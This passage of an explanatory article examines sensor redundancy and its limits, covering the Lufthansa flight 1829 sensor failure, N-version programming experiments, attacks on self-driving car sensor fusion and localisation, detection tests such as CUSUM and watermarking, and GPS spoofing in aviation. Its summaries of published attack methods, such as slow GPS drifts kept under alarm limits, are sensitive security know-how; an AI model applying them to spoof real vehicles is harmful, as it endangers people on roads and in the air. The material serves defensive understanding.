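The third sensor worked correctly throughout, but it had no influence on the calculation because the computers used only the first two sensors as long as they accepted both. The computers also compared all three readings with their average, and 62 seconds after the autopilot went off, they rejected the third sensor for being too far from the other two. Using the median would have failed as well, because with two readings stuck at 4.2 and 4.6, the middle value always lies between them, whatever the third sensor reports.

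The rejection also misled the airline's technicians. A fault message on board named the third sensor, and they at first suggested switching off the unit that processed its data. The crew tried this, saw no change and switched it back on. The technicians then looked at the readings from all three sensors, which the aircraft had sent automatically, and suspected that the two that agreed were frozen. At 8:59 the crew switched off the second sensor's unit, which disabled the stall protection. Until then, the commander had needed to hold the stick more than halfway back for nearly an hour to keep the aircraft level. The aircraft landed safely at 9:49.

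Airbus inferred from the flight data that the vanes had frozen. When the manufacturer examined the sensors in the BFU's presence, nobody found contamination, damage or a defect that would explain the blockage. All three vanes had flown through the same rain and cold, yet only two stuck, so a design that is vulnerable to cold need not fail in every copy on every flight. The BFU was still estimating the likelihood of a repeat from airlines' records of how often single sensors get stuck. Multiplying those rates together would greatly underestimate that likelihood if the same weather tends to freeze several vanes at once.

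Airbus's interim remedy was for crews to switch off two of the three units if this happened again, giving up redundancy to disable the protection. The regulators then addressed the shared design. *AD 2015-0135R3*, a directive from the European aviation safety agency (EASA), describes how Airbus told airlines to remove one model of sensor sooner and how the agency shortened its own deadlines to match. A US Department of Transportation rule also requires airlines to replace certain sensors.

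Nobody attacked flight 1829, but the outcome was what an attacker would want. The false readings agreed with each other and stayed within the normal range, so the system's check rejected the only sensor that was right. A careful attacker would have varied the false readings, but these never changed, so a check for suspiciously constant readings might have caught them.

### Programs written by separate teams

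Redundant channels often run the same software, and identical programs make identical mistakes when they receive the same data. An obvious remedy, called N-version programming, is to have separate teams write the program from the same specification and choose the output by vote. Its supporters expected separate teams to make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

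Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not filter out the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program already tested on several million.

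The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 percent of cases. The paper's statistics imply that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct on paper but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Isolation did not prevent shared faults, since all those found in the early analysis occurred at both universities. Even the student with the most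 experience of real-time programming, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

#### The dispute and what later work supports

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had measured a casual classroom process. They argued that stricter development rules would have eliminated most of the faults before the programs went into use. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

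In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because a vote fails when programs are wrong on the same input, whatever the cause. Many of the joint failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. They also pointed out that the UCLA group had not tested for independence, and that its 64-page specification described the algorithms in so much detail that the programs could differ little.

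The best evidence on the disputed point comes from a NASA-led study of 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Four universities took part, and the development method closely resembled the one used at UCLA. According to Knight and Leveson, it also found that failures were not independent, and one of their critics was in the group that reached this conclusion. Their reply compares the average failure rates:

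| Experiment | Programs | Test cases | One program fails | A vote of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 |
| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| Kelly (UCLA) | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Voting made failures about 17 times rarer in the 1986 experiment and 30 times rarer in the NASA one. But a vote of three of the 1986 programs still failed in about 40 cases in a million, compared with about one if the programs had failed independently. In the beta-factor model, the joint failures correspond to a β of roughly 0.06, close to the value assumed for the seismometers. Voting barely helped in the UCLA experiment, although Knight and Leveson concede that its 100 cases may have been unusually hard.

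Students wrote these small programs, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications. The critics' prediction that a better process would restore independence still lacks support, and testing could not confirm it for the most critical systems. US regulators want critical aircraft systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level.

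Developers long used N-version programming mostly for safety-critical systems, because *N* programs cost about *N* times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce and that people have begun to experiment with writing many versions of a program from one specification. But the lower cost does not necessarily make the versions more independent. If one model writes them all, the same misunderstanding of the specification could end up in every version, much as the students shared a gap in their knowledge of geometry.

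### Reducing shared causes

Once a system has three channels, removing a shared cause of failure usually helps more than adding a channel. If the designers of the seismometer system cut β from 0.05 to 0.01, the 2-of-3 rule gives a false-alarm chance of about 0.00039. With β at 0.05, even a hundred identical channels could not bring that chance below 0.0005.

Engineers can find the shared causes by tracing each channel from the ground to the vote and noting everything that two or more channels share. Knight and Leveson observe that hardware designers work out how parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make their designs fail differently.

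Xiao and colleagues rate better filtering of power-supply disturbances inside a sensor as low in cost. The filtering weakens conducted interference before it becomes a false reading. They also describe a dummy circuit that reacts to electrical interference just as the real sensor does but ignores the quantity the sensor measures. This shared weakness helps reveal an attack, because a change in the dummy's output means that interference is present.

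Maintenance crews can work on one sensor per visit, so that a mistake like the one at Perpignan affects one vane and leaves the others as a check, but the aircraft then spends more time on the ground. Software updates can be staggered in the same way, though different versions then run side by side for a while.

Full diversity costs much more. Xiao and colleagues compare 15 defences and rate only redundant sensors as high in purchase cost, burden on the user and maintenance. Adding motion sensors to a drone, for example, means redesigning its circuit board and control software. Their cheaper alternative is the accelerometer with several sensing elements, but these elements still share a housing and probably a power supply.

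If an airliner has two vanes of one make and a third of another, a design fault in the matching pair could still produce two wrong readings that outvote the third. To prevent this, the airliner would need three makes, each with its own spare parts, tests and training. Sensors of different makes also disagree slightly when all are working correctly, which makes a false reading harder to detect.

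## Does combining cameras, lidar and radar protect a self-driving vehicle?

Self-driving cars already have much of the sensor diversity that is costly to add to aircraft. By 2021, companies such as Waymo, Pony.ai and Baidu typically combined cameras with lidar (Cao, Wang and colleagues, *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, 2021). Many vehicles also carry radar.

A camera records colour and texture but doesn't measure distance directly. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, so a pulse that returns after 0.2 microseconds has hit something 30 metres away. Repeating this in many directions gives a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar uses radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching. It works in fog and rain but shows less detail. A sticker on a road sign changes the camera image but barely changes the sign's shape, so the lidar points stay almost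 the same.

A self-driving car uses its sensors to work out what is around it (perception) and where it is (localisation). Localisation usually combines satellite positioning (GPS), motion sensors and a comparison of lidar scans with a stored map. Sensor fusion can fail in either task, but in different ways.

### Where the readings are combined

Some systems combine raw data by projecting each lidar point onto the camera image, which assigns distances to parts of the image. This requires exact knowledge of how the two sensors are mounted. If an attacker shifts the lidar points, the software assigns the wrong distance to an object that the camera recorded correctly.

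Other systems combine learned features. A neural network turns each sensor's data into a set of numbers that describe shapes and surfaces, and another network merges these sets. The system learns how much to rely on each sensor from training data, which normally contains no attacks. It can be hard to tell afterwards which sensor determined the result.

Even genuine data can mislead such a network if they arrive late. In *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran BEVFusion, a widely used fusion program, on recorded driving data and delayed the lidar data by one second. The program misplaced objects and missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. An object moving at 10 metres per second relative to the car moves 10 metres during that delay, so the camera and lidar data no longer match.

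A third approach combines the objects each sensor has already detected. Separate programs draw a box around each object in the camera and lidar data, and another program matches the boxes if they overlap enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two equal boxes are offset by half their width, they score 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or a third. If the threshold is a half, the program treats one car as two objects. An attacker who cannot hide the car may still be able to prevent the match by shifting one of the boxes.

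The effect of falsifying one sensor depends on how the system treats objects that only one sensor reports. An attacker can create a phantom object if the system keeps everything either sensor reports, or hide a real obstacle if it keeps only what both report. The reactor's voting rules involve the same trade-off between false alarms and misses. Under the sparse observability condition, the system can't tell which sensor is false from two sensors alone. An independent radar detection could break the tie, although radar may miss details that the other two record.

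Cao and colleagues note that fixed rules for combining detections are easier to inspect than a neural network, and that designers can add safety rules to them. Combining sensor data earlier, before objects are detected, can be more accurate because a bounding box leaves out faint evidence that might have confirmed an object.

### How much fusion helps

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested the software that Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, uses to estimate a vehicle's position by combining sensor data. The software received a GPS position once a second and a lidar position five times a second. For each ten-second period of a drive, the researchers searched for the false GPS readings that would push the estimated position furthest to the side.

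On a simulated drive with noise-free sensors, the false readings never moved the car's estimated position by more than 7.6 centimetres, because the lidar kept correcting it. Without the lidar positions, the error grew exponentially. The estimate would have to shift by at least 0.895 metres to take the car off a local road. On a real four-minute drive in Sunnyvale, California, even the worst false readings caused a smaller shift than that in 76 percent of the periods.

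The protection from having several sensors also depended on the quality of the fusion software. Randomly chosen false positions reached the off-road distance in only 3.7 percent of attempts against Apollo, but in more than 95 percent against two fusion programs built for general robotics. Apollo's position was normally accurate to about 5 centimetres, while the other two were off by more than a metre even without an attack.

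The evidence that fusion helps perception is thinner. Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and cite benchmark tests in which fusion was more robust against attacks on a single sensor, but they give no figure for the improvement. Their reasoning is plausible, since a camera may still detect a car that an attacker has removed from the lidar data. However, of the review's 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had tested only 4 against a fused system, so the success rates of the other 55 don't show how well those attacks would work on a car with several kinds of sensor. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) similarly found that most of 48 studies of attacks on perception dealt with one sensor at a time.

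### When one sensor takes over

Apollo's localisation uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the car's position and then corrects the prediction with each new reading. It gives more weight to whichever is more certain. If *P* is the variance of the prediction (the square of its typical error) and *R* is the variance of the reading, the filter moves its estimate towards the reading by the fraction

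*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*).

Before doing so, it tests whether the reading is an outlier. A common test rejects a reading if its squared difference from the prediction, divided by *P* + *R*, exceeds 3.841. A genuine reading would fail this test about one time in twenty.

Suppose the GPS receiver has a typical error of 0.2 metres. The table compares two moments, one when the filter's prediction is precise and one when it is not:

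| | Precise prediction | Uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the prediction | 0.1 m | 0.4 m |
| Fraction *K* of the difference that the filter accepts | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Largest difference that passes the outlier test | 0.44 m | 0.88 m |
| Largest shift from one false reading | 0.09 m | 0.70 m |

Uncertainty helps the attacker because it makes the filter accept larger differences and give them more weight. The false reading then lowers the calculated uncertainty, in this example from 0.4 metres to about 0.18 metres. If a correct lidar position with a typical error of 0.2 metres arrives next, it lies 0.70 metres from the estimate. The filter now accepts differences of at most 0.53 metres, so it rejects the correct reading as an outlier. With the precise prediction, the lidar position would be only 0.09 metres from the estimate and would pull it back towards the true position.

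Shen and colleagues call this a take-over effect. On the Sunnyvale drive, it built up over several readings and could move the estimate by more than 2 metres in 14 percent of the ten-second periods. It happened mainly when the lidar position and the filter's estimate were both uncertain because of ordinary noise and inaccuracies that designers can't remove entirely. The rest of the car might not prevent the resulting accident, because in such systems perception looks for obstacles while localisation alone has to keep the car on the road. The car can therefore steer off the road even when its cameras and lidar detect every obstacle correctly.

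An attack that exploited these moments succeeded on all six recorded drives tested. When it could last two minutes, it shifted the car's estimated position far enough to send the car off the road in at least 97 percent of attempts and into the opposite lane in at least 91.3 percent. These figures use the attack settings that worked best for each drive. With settings chosen beforehand, the rates were 84.2 percent for leaving the road and 80.7 percent for entering the opposite lane. The team assumed that the attacker could follow the car and reliably control its GPS position, but for five of the drives they also assumed an ideal lidar position, which made the attack harder. The success rates come from recorded sensor data, not from attacks on a car in traffic.

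Synced (2021) reports that the researchers warned 29 companies developing or testing self-driving vehicles. Seventeen had begun to investigate and one had started work on a fix. The researchers also advised companies to keep safety drivers in their cars for now.

*The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested Apollo's fusion and two other systems and found that the weakness remained after the 2020 software. Shen's team had found that the car's motion hardly mattered, but the newer tests showed that the filter gives GPS more weight during some kinds of motion, such as acceleration. When the attack took this into account, its success rate rose from 59.5 to 82 percent for making the car leave the road and from 45.5 to 73.5 percent for making it enter the opposite lane. The team also reports that the attack worked on real vehicles. The lower starting figures suggest that the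 success of the 2020 attack depends considerably on the drive and the settings, but an 82 percent success rate is still far too high for a safety system.

Dominance by one sensor also explains the attacks on tilt-measuring units mentioned earlier, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Nashimoto and colleagues. Mitsubishi Electric later developed a check for such units, according to Help Net Security's *Mitsubishi Electric develops security technology to detect attacks on equipment sensors*. The check calculates the Earth's gravity or magnetism in two ways from values inside the fusion software and compares the results. It needs no new hardware, but it treats only inconsistencies of more than 42 percent as attacks, so an attack that causes a smaller inconsistency could go undetected.

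### One object that misleads two sensors

People trust combined sensors because they assume an attacker can't mislead all of them at once. Cao and colleagues tested whether a single physical object could mislead both camera and lidar. They used a computer to alter the shape of ordinary road objects, such as a traffic cone, until the recognition software for both sensors failed to detect them. As in the suspected heating of the Paris weather station, the attack changed the scene and the sensors measured it correctly.

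Researchers tested three types of object against the fusion software in Apollo and in Autoware, another open-source driving system. In 100 recorded driving scenes for each type, the objects escaped detection more than 91 percent of the time. An object designed for one fusion program also worked against another about 75 percent of the time, so an attacker might not need the full knowledge of the car's software that the main tests assumed. That knowledge would be harder to obtain for a commercial vehicle than for an open-source one.

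The physical tests were more limited, and none had a full-size self-driving car drive towards the object using both sensors. A lidar mounted on a real vehicle failed to detect a 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature set-up with a camera and lidar, both sensors missed the object at 85 to 90 percent of 20 randomly chosen positions. The collisions happened only in a simulator, where an Apollo car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one.

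The fusion software that Cao and colleagues attacked did not use radar. They argue that a separate emergency brake with radar might not prevent the crash, citing a study in which such brakes in popular cars failed to avoid 60 percent of crashes. A brake that prevented the other 40 percent would still be useful, if its radar detected the object.

Experiments have shown that an attacker may not need to mislead both the camera and the lidar. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, deceived a fusion network through the camera image alone, making objects disappear or creating false ones despite intact lidar data. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes another attack through the camera, although these networks usually get more of their information about an object's position from lidar. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera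 Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, hid a car by adding a limited number of false lidar points above it while leaving the images unchanged.

In all three cases, one sensor still supplied correct data. But a learned fusion network has no built-in rule to favour an intact sensor, and its training may never have included a case where one sensor's data was deliberately falsified. The correct data can therefore have too little influence on the result.

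An attack can still deceive several sensors at once. Khan, Islam and Hasan describe work by Zhu and colleagues in which objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar together. In their own simulation, Khan, Islam and Hasan combined false infrared light with false lidar signals to create a phantom object. The simulation was entirely digital, so it reveals a weakness in the logic that combines sensor data but does not show that someone could coordinate the two signals beside a road.

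Attackers face further obstacles with real vehicles. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, and that it is still difficult to create convincing false objects within 5 metres. A close object should produce many lidar points, and they all have to be consistent. The car's tracking software may also ignore an object that disappears for only one frame. Many attacks that work on a single recorded frame would therefore fail to make a car brake or crash.

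### Which defences work against an attacker who adapts?

A self-driving car can defend against false positions by comparing its estimated position with lane markings. In a lane 3.6 metres wide, the middle of a centred car is 1.8 metres from each line. If localisation puts the car in the centre but the camera shows the left line only 1 metre from the car's middle, the two differ by 0.8 metres and at least one must be wrong. The camera measurement does not depend on GPS or on the localisation filter, which false GPS signals may have corrupted.

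*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes such a defence, called LD³, which also tries to stop the car safely in its lane. On recorded sensor data, it detected the existing GPS attack every time and raised no false alarms. It also worked in tests on Apollo and Autoware, both in simulation and in physical driving. In *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a camera and a detailed map in a similar way but then calculated a corrected position. They tested this in the Carla driving simulator and on a public dataset.

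LD³ achieved its perfect score against an attack devised before the defence existed. An attacker who knows about the check could keep the shift below its alarm level, but this limits the harm because a car that stays close enough to the centre of its lane doesn't leave the road. The attacker could also try to cause errors in the lane-detection software. This would require a coordinated attack on the camera, though Zhang, Luo and colleagues list published attacks that cause such errors. The check also gets little information where lane markings are worn or covered by snow.

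Relying more heavily on the lidar position would not solve the problem either. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) presents an attack on lidar-based localisation that selects locations based on how vulnerable scan-to-map matching is there. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) points out that a false GPS route can agree with both the car's real movements and the road network. Comparing numbers inside the fusion filter may then not reveal the attack. The study proposes a detector based on a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text together. A vehicle with several antennas could instead compare the directions from which satellite signals arrive, but many vehicles lack this hardware.

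Checks over time can expose a fake object because it is hard to keep one consistent across frames. A real car moves smoothly and stops laser beams from reaching anything behind it, while false lidar points may jump about or leave the background visible through a supposedly solid object. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite a study of attacks on software that predicts other vehicles' paths, which found that misleading the software over six frames was substantially harder than over one. An attacker who adapts to these checks must therefore create an object that is plausible in every frame and moves plausibly between frames.

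The same software can also magnify an error. Zhang, Luo and colleagues changed the label of a nearby vehicle from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second in recorded data. The tracking program treated the motorcycle as a new object and discarded the car's history, so the prediction program briefly had no path for a vehicle that was still there. The altered labels were simulated, but the test shows that software that requires objects to be consistent can drop a real vehicle if it handles an inconsistency badly.

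Training against attacks means adding altered images or lidar data to a network's training data. This can make familiar attacks less effective, but many of these methods offer no guarantee, and an attacker can search for a change that still works against the newly trained network. Zhang, Luo and colleagues regard such adaptive attacks as a significant remaining challenge. Good performance against the attacks used in training is therefore weak evidence that the network will resist new ones.

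A certified defence is meant to break this cycle by proving that no change within a stated limit can alter the network's result, whatever method the attacker uses. Researchers have applied certification to systems that combine sensors, but ordinary sensor fusion has no such guarantee. The value of the proof depends on whether real attacks stay within the limit.

Suppose a guarantee covers changes to at most 2 percent of a camera image. A false pattern that fills 1 percent of the image at 20 metres fills about 4 percent at 10 metres, because halving the distance doubles both its width and its height. The guarantee no longer applies within about 14 metres. That may not matter for an obstacle the car has already detected from further away, but it does for one that first comes into view at 10 metres. The guarantee also doesn't cover altered lidar points unless the proof covers both sensors together.

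Robots that plan their actions with vision-language models raise a similar question, but the driving results don't transfer directly to them. The tests above mostly used separate programs for detection, tracking and planning, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues excluded designs built around one large model. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) names the fragility of combined perception as an overlooked challenge, drawing on more than 500 papers about machines that act in the physical world and related AI systems.

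### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor?

Tesla is the best-known carmaker to rely on cameras without lidar. One argument for this approach is cost. Khan, Islam and Hasan describe cameras as inexpensive compared with lidar and radar, and as the preferred sensor in many vehicles. Cameras also provide the detail needed to read signs and recognise pedestrians, and software can build a three-dimensional picture from several cameras. A car needs cameras in any case, since lidar cannot detect whether a traffic light is red or green.

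Adding sensors can also weaken security, because an attacker can target each new sensor as well as the rule that resolves disagreements between sensors. For example, in the take-over of Apollo's localisation, the filter used a false GPS position to reject a correct lidar one. A vehicle that did not use GPS or lidar to steer could not fail in exactly that way.

The argument for adding lidar and radar is that they measure distance, whereas cameras only infer it and perform poorly in the dark. Several cameras give a vehicle different viewpoints, but they are all the same type of sensor, so a false image projected onto the road appears in every camera facing it. Comparing viewpoints may reveal that a supposed pedestrian is flat, but a lidar can measure directly that nothing stands there.

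The experiments in which false images deceived a fusion network despite correct lidar data show that adding lidar doesn't automatically stop an attack on the camera. They do not show that removing lidar would make the car safer. Without it, the car would lose evidence that could have exposed the false image. Tests of isolated recognition programs cannot settle which design is safer, so a fair test would run the same attacks on two complete vehicles, one with cameras alone and one with several kinds of sensor, and count both phantom braking and missed obstacles.

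Against semantic attacks, the better-supported choice is to use several kinds of sensor and compare their separate results before or alongside fusion. LD³ did this with lane markings and detected an attack that the fusion filter had accepted. Lidar or radar adds much less protection if a single network merges its data with the camera's and nothing else in the car checks whether they agree.

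## What should a system do when its sensors disagree?

When sensors disagree, a system has to detect the disagreement, identify the false source and keep operating safely. It can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. On Lufthansa flight 1829, the computers detected that the three angle-of-attack sensors disagreed but then rejected the only correct one.

A system can sometimes stay safe without identifying the false source. If one instrument puts an aircraft 300 metres above a ridge and another puts it 900 metres above, climbing is safe in both cases, as long as the air above is clear. A ship in a narrow channel has a harder problem if two receivers place it on opposite sides of the centre line, because steering to correct one position makes the other worse. It may have to slow down until it can check its position against a third source, such as radar.

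### Residual tests and cumulative tests

The simplest way to detect a disagreement is to compare each residual with a fixed limit. Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, simulate a drone that uses the same kind of outlier test as a self-driving car's localisation filter, extended to check several numbers at once. The limit is 7.81 for the three numbers in a lidar position and 12.59 for the six in a satellite position and velocity, and readings again exceed it 5 percent of the time without any attack. At ten readings a second, each sensor would cause a false alarm about every two seconds. That rate is tolerable if the system only ignores the flagged reading, but not if each alarm makes the drone land.

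Raising the limit reduces false alarms but delays the detection of small errors. A cumulative test avoids much of this delay by adding up small deviations. The best-known version, CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running total:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *r*(*t*) − *b*)

Here *r* is the residual, measured in standard deviations of the normal noise, and *b* is an allowance subtracted at each step. Ordinary noise averages out, so the total keeps falling back to zero. A lasting error larger than *b* raises the total until it passes the alarm limit. A second total detects errors in the other direction in the same way.

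The table assumes one reading a second, independent noise that follows a normal distribution, and an allowance of 0.5:

| Test | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a lasting error of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Single reading, limit 3 | 6 minutes | 44 seconds |
| Single reading, limit 5 | 20 days | 9 hours |
| Cumulative, limit 5 | 8 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Cumulative, limit 10 | 20 hours | 20 seconds |

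The cumulative test is much better at finding small, lasting errors. But an attacker who chooses every reading can hold the residual at exactly 0.5 times the normal noise, so the total never rises. If that noise is 5 metres and the prediction is accurate, the attacker can sustain an error of only 2.5 metres. If the prediction can drift, the error can be much larger.

### A drift slower than the expected error

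An inertial navigation system calculates its position from measured acceleration and rotation. It receives no radio signals, so false ones cannot affect it directly, but its small errors build up over time. If its position error can grow by one nautical mile per hour, any comparison with the satellite position must tolerate a difference that grows by about half a metre every second.

A false satellite position that drifts slightly more slowly than this looks like ordinary inertial error. After 30 minutes it could be

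0.514 × 1,800 ≈ 930 metres

from the truth without causing an alarm. This figure assumes that the inertial system happens to be accurate. If it drifts at its full rate in the same direction as the false signal, the satellite position can be 1,850 metres off before the two differ by 930. If it drifts the other way, the difference grows faster and exposes the attack. An attacker who cannot measure the inertial error therefore takes a risk.

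A cumulative test doesn't solve this problem, because a healthy inertial system can also produce a steady error in one direction. A source whose error doesn't grow over time is more useful. If a ground beacon gives the aircraft's distance to within 400 metres, a false drift directly towards or away from the beacon exceeds that margin after about 13 minutes.

Many navigation systems use satellite positions to correct the inertial estimate. If an attacker makes the satellite position drift slowly, the inertial estimate drifts with it and the two still agree. A second inertial estimate that receives no satellite corrections provides an independent check, though it becomes less accurate as the journey goes on.

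Radar tracking has the same weakness. *SpoofTrackBench* (Le and Le, 2025) describes trackers with a "gate" around the target's predicted position, which works like an outlier test. If false detections move one metre at a time, each can pass a 10-metre gate, and the next prediction then starts from a slightly wrong position.

### Telling a brief fault from a sustained attack

A sensor that gives a false reading may recover by itself. A GPS receiver fails in a tunnel, and a wheel encoder overestimates speed when a tyre slips. Permanently ignoring such a sensor would throw away useful data. In *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults*, Park, Ivanov and colleagues therefore set a maximum number of false readings for each sensor in any window of a given length. Their method treats a sensor that exceeds this limit as attacked. A permanently damaged sensor would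 exceed it too, so the method can separate brief errors from lasting ones but can't tell whether damage or an attack caused a lasting error.

The system does not know the true value, so it counts disagreements between pairs of sensors. If two readings are further apart than their error limits allow, at least one must be false. On the LandShark robot, with ten readings a second and a window of 50, the allowance was 11 false readings for each wheel encoder and 9 for the GPS receiver. An encoder and the GPS receiver could therefore disagree up to 20 times in five seconds without either exceeding its allowance. A 21st disagreement means that at least one has exceeded it. Identifying which one requires a limit on the number of attacked sensors. If at most one of the three is under attack, a sensor that disagrees too often with both others must be the one under attack.

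Park and colleagues recorded data from the real robot and added simulated attacks on one sensor:

| | One reading at a time | 10 readings | 50 readings | 200 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms without an attack | 0.06% | 0.64% | 0% | 0% |
| Detected: constant error of 0.8 m/s | 62.7% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Detected: random error of up to 0.8 m/s | 4.9% | 36.1% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Detected: values fitted to the other sensors' readings | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |

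The single-reading test needed wide error limits to avoid flagging ordinary errors, but those limits also let attacks through. Longer windows allowed narrower limits and took only slightly longer to reach their full detection rate. None of the windows helped against an attacker who saw the other readings first and chose a value compatible with them. In simulations with 15 sensors, seven of them under attack, some versions did detect this attacker, probably because more sensors create more pairs that can conflict.

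The absence of false alarms at longer windows also depends on the allowances, which came from about four minutes of driving on grass, asphalt and snow. A surface that causes more wheel slip could make the system flag an encoder that isn't under attack.

### Making a small secret change

A system can test its sensors by making a small change and checking for the expected response, without waiting for readings to conflict. In physical watermarking, the controller adds a secret random pattern to its commands. A water plant, for example, might speed a pump up or slow it down slightly each second. If an attacker replays yesterday's flow readings, the values will be plausible but will not follow today's pattern.

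Suppose each change to the pump's speed moves the true flow up or down by 0.5 litres per second, while the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 2 litres per second. A single reading is almost useless for telling genuine data from replayed data, so the controller combines many. It takes the difference between each reading and the flow expected without the pattern, reverses the sign if the pump slowed down, and averages the results. The average is near 0.5 for genuine readings and near zero for replayed ones. The random error in the average of *N* readings is 2/√*N*. With 144 readings the error is 0.17, about a third of 0.5, so the controller can tell the two cases apart fairly reliably. Halving the change to the pump disturbs the plant less but requires 576 readings for the same reliability.

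An attacker who learns the watermark pattern can imitate the response to it. This simple version of watermarking also misses an attacker who adds 10 litres per second to every genuine reading, because the pattern is still in the readings. Tian and colleagues note that watermarking often depends on a trusted sender and receiver.

Their own method assumes an attacker who knows the machine's equations, its normal control rule and the alarm limits, but not the movements that the method adds. It divides the sensors into trusted and suspect ones. From the trusted readings and the known commands, it calculates the range of values that each suspect sensor could report if it were not under attack. It then adds movements that push this range away from the values the attacker would be expected to send. If the assumptions hold, a reading outside the range proves an attack, but a reading inside it doesn't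 show whether there is one.

In the simulation, a drone flew a spiral path while an attacker falsified its satellite and lidar positions together. The ordinary residual test raised no alarm, even though the drone visibly left its path. With the added movements, the method detected the weaker of two attacks after 1.7 seconds on the satellite receiver and 4.6 seconds on the lidar. It detected the stronger attack after 0.7 and 1.4 seconds, respectively.

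The method could add up to 2 metres per second squared of acceleration in each direction, about 16 times what the drone needed for its normal turn. This might be acceptable for five seconds in open air, but less so beside a building or with passengers on board. The simulation also started the check at the moment the attack began, and its trusted motion sensor measured speed directly, without accumulating error. A real inertial system drifts, which widens the range of readings that could occur without an attack and makes an attack harder to detect.

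### False satellite positions in aviation

Aviation has more experience of spoofing than any laboratory. Satellite navigation signals are weak when they reach the Earth, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or replace them with stronger false ones (spoofing). The interference usually comes from armed forces defending against drones and missiles, but airliners flying through the area receive it too.

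The rate of GPS signal loss rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025, according to airline data in IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). These figures count lost signals, so they measure jamming better than successful spoofing. MDZ's *Tu avión se desvía 1.000 millas*, a Spanish version of a BBC World Service report, gives spoofing figures from the firm SkAI Data Services. Cases in the Baltic region rose from 17,243 in 2024 to 59,447 in 2025. In the Gulf, 99 flights reported spoofing in February 2026 and 5,381 in March, after the war with Iran began. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (2026) reports that interference affects about 900 flights a day worldwide.

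Many of these false positions are easy to recognise. In spring 2026, an aircraft carrying the British defence secretary over Estonia broadcast a position 300 kilometres away, above a lake near St Petersburg, and a speed of 11 kilometres per hour. The crew switched to an older, less accurate navigation system. More than 100 passenger aircraft broadcast false positions in the same area that day. A jump of this size fails even a crude residual test, so these incidents provide little evidence of how well crews or aircraft would cope with a slow drift.

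A false position still affects other equipment after it has been recognised. An aircraft's terrain warning system compares its satellite position with a stored map of the ground. If the false position puts the aircraft near a mountain, the system issues a pull-up warning, even if the aircraft is at a safe altitude. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) reports that false warnings have led to steep climbs that crews had not coordinated with air traffic control. A pull-up warning also takes priority over an alert about nearby aircraft, so a false one can increase the risk of a mid-air collision.

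Satellite receivers also supply the time. Boeing (2026) lists shifts in time and date among the observed effects. According to EASA, a false time can affect clocks, fuel calculations and the flight management system, and can cause an aircraft to discard text messages from air traffic control. One false signal can disrupt navigation, warnings and communication together, like a common-cause failure. Some effects outlast the signal. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover.

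#### What crews are supposed to do

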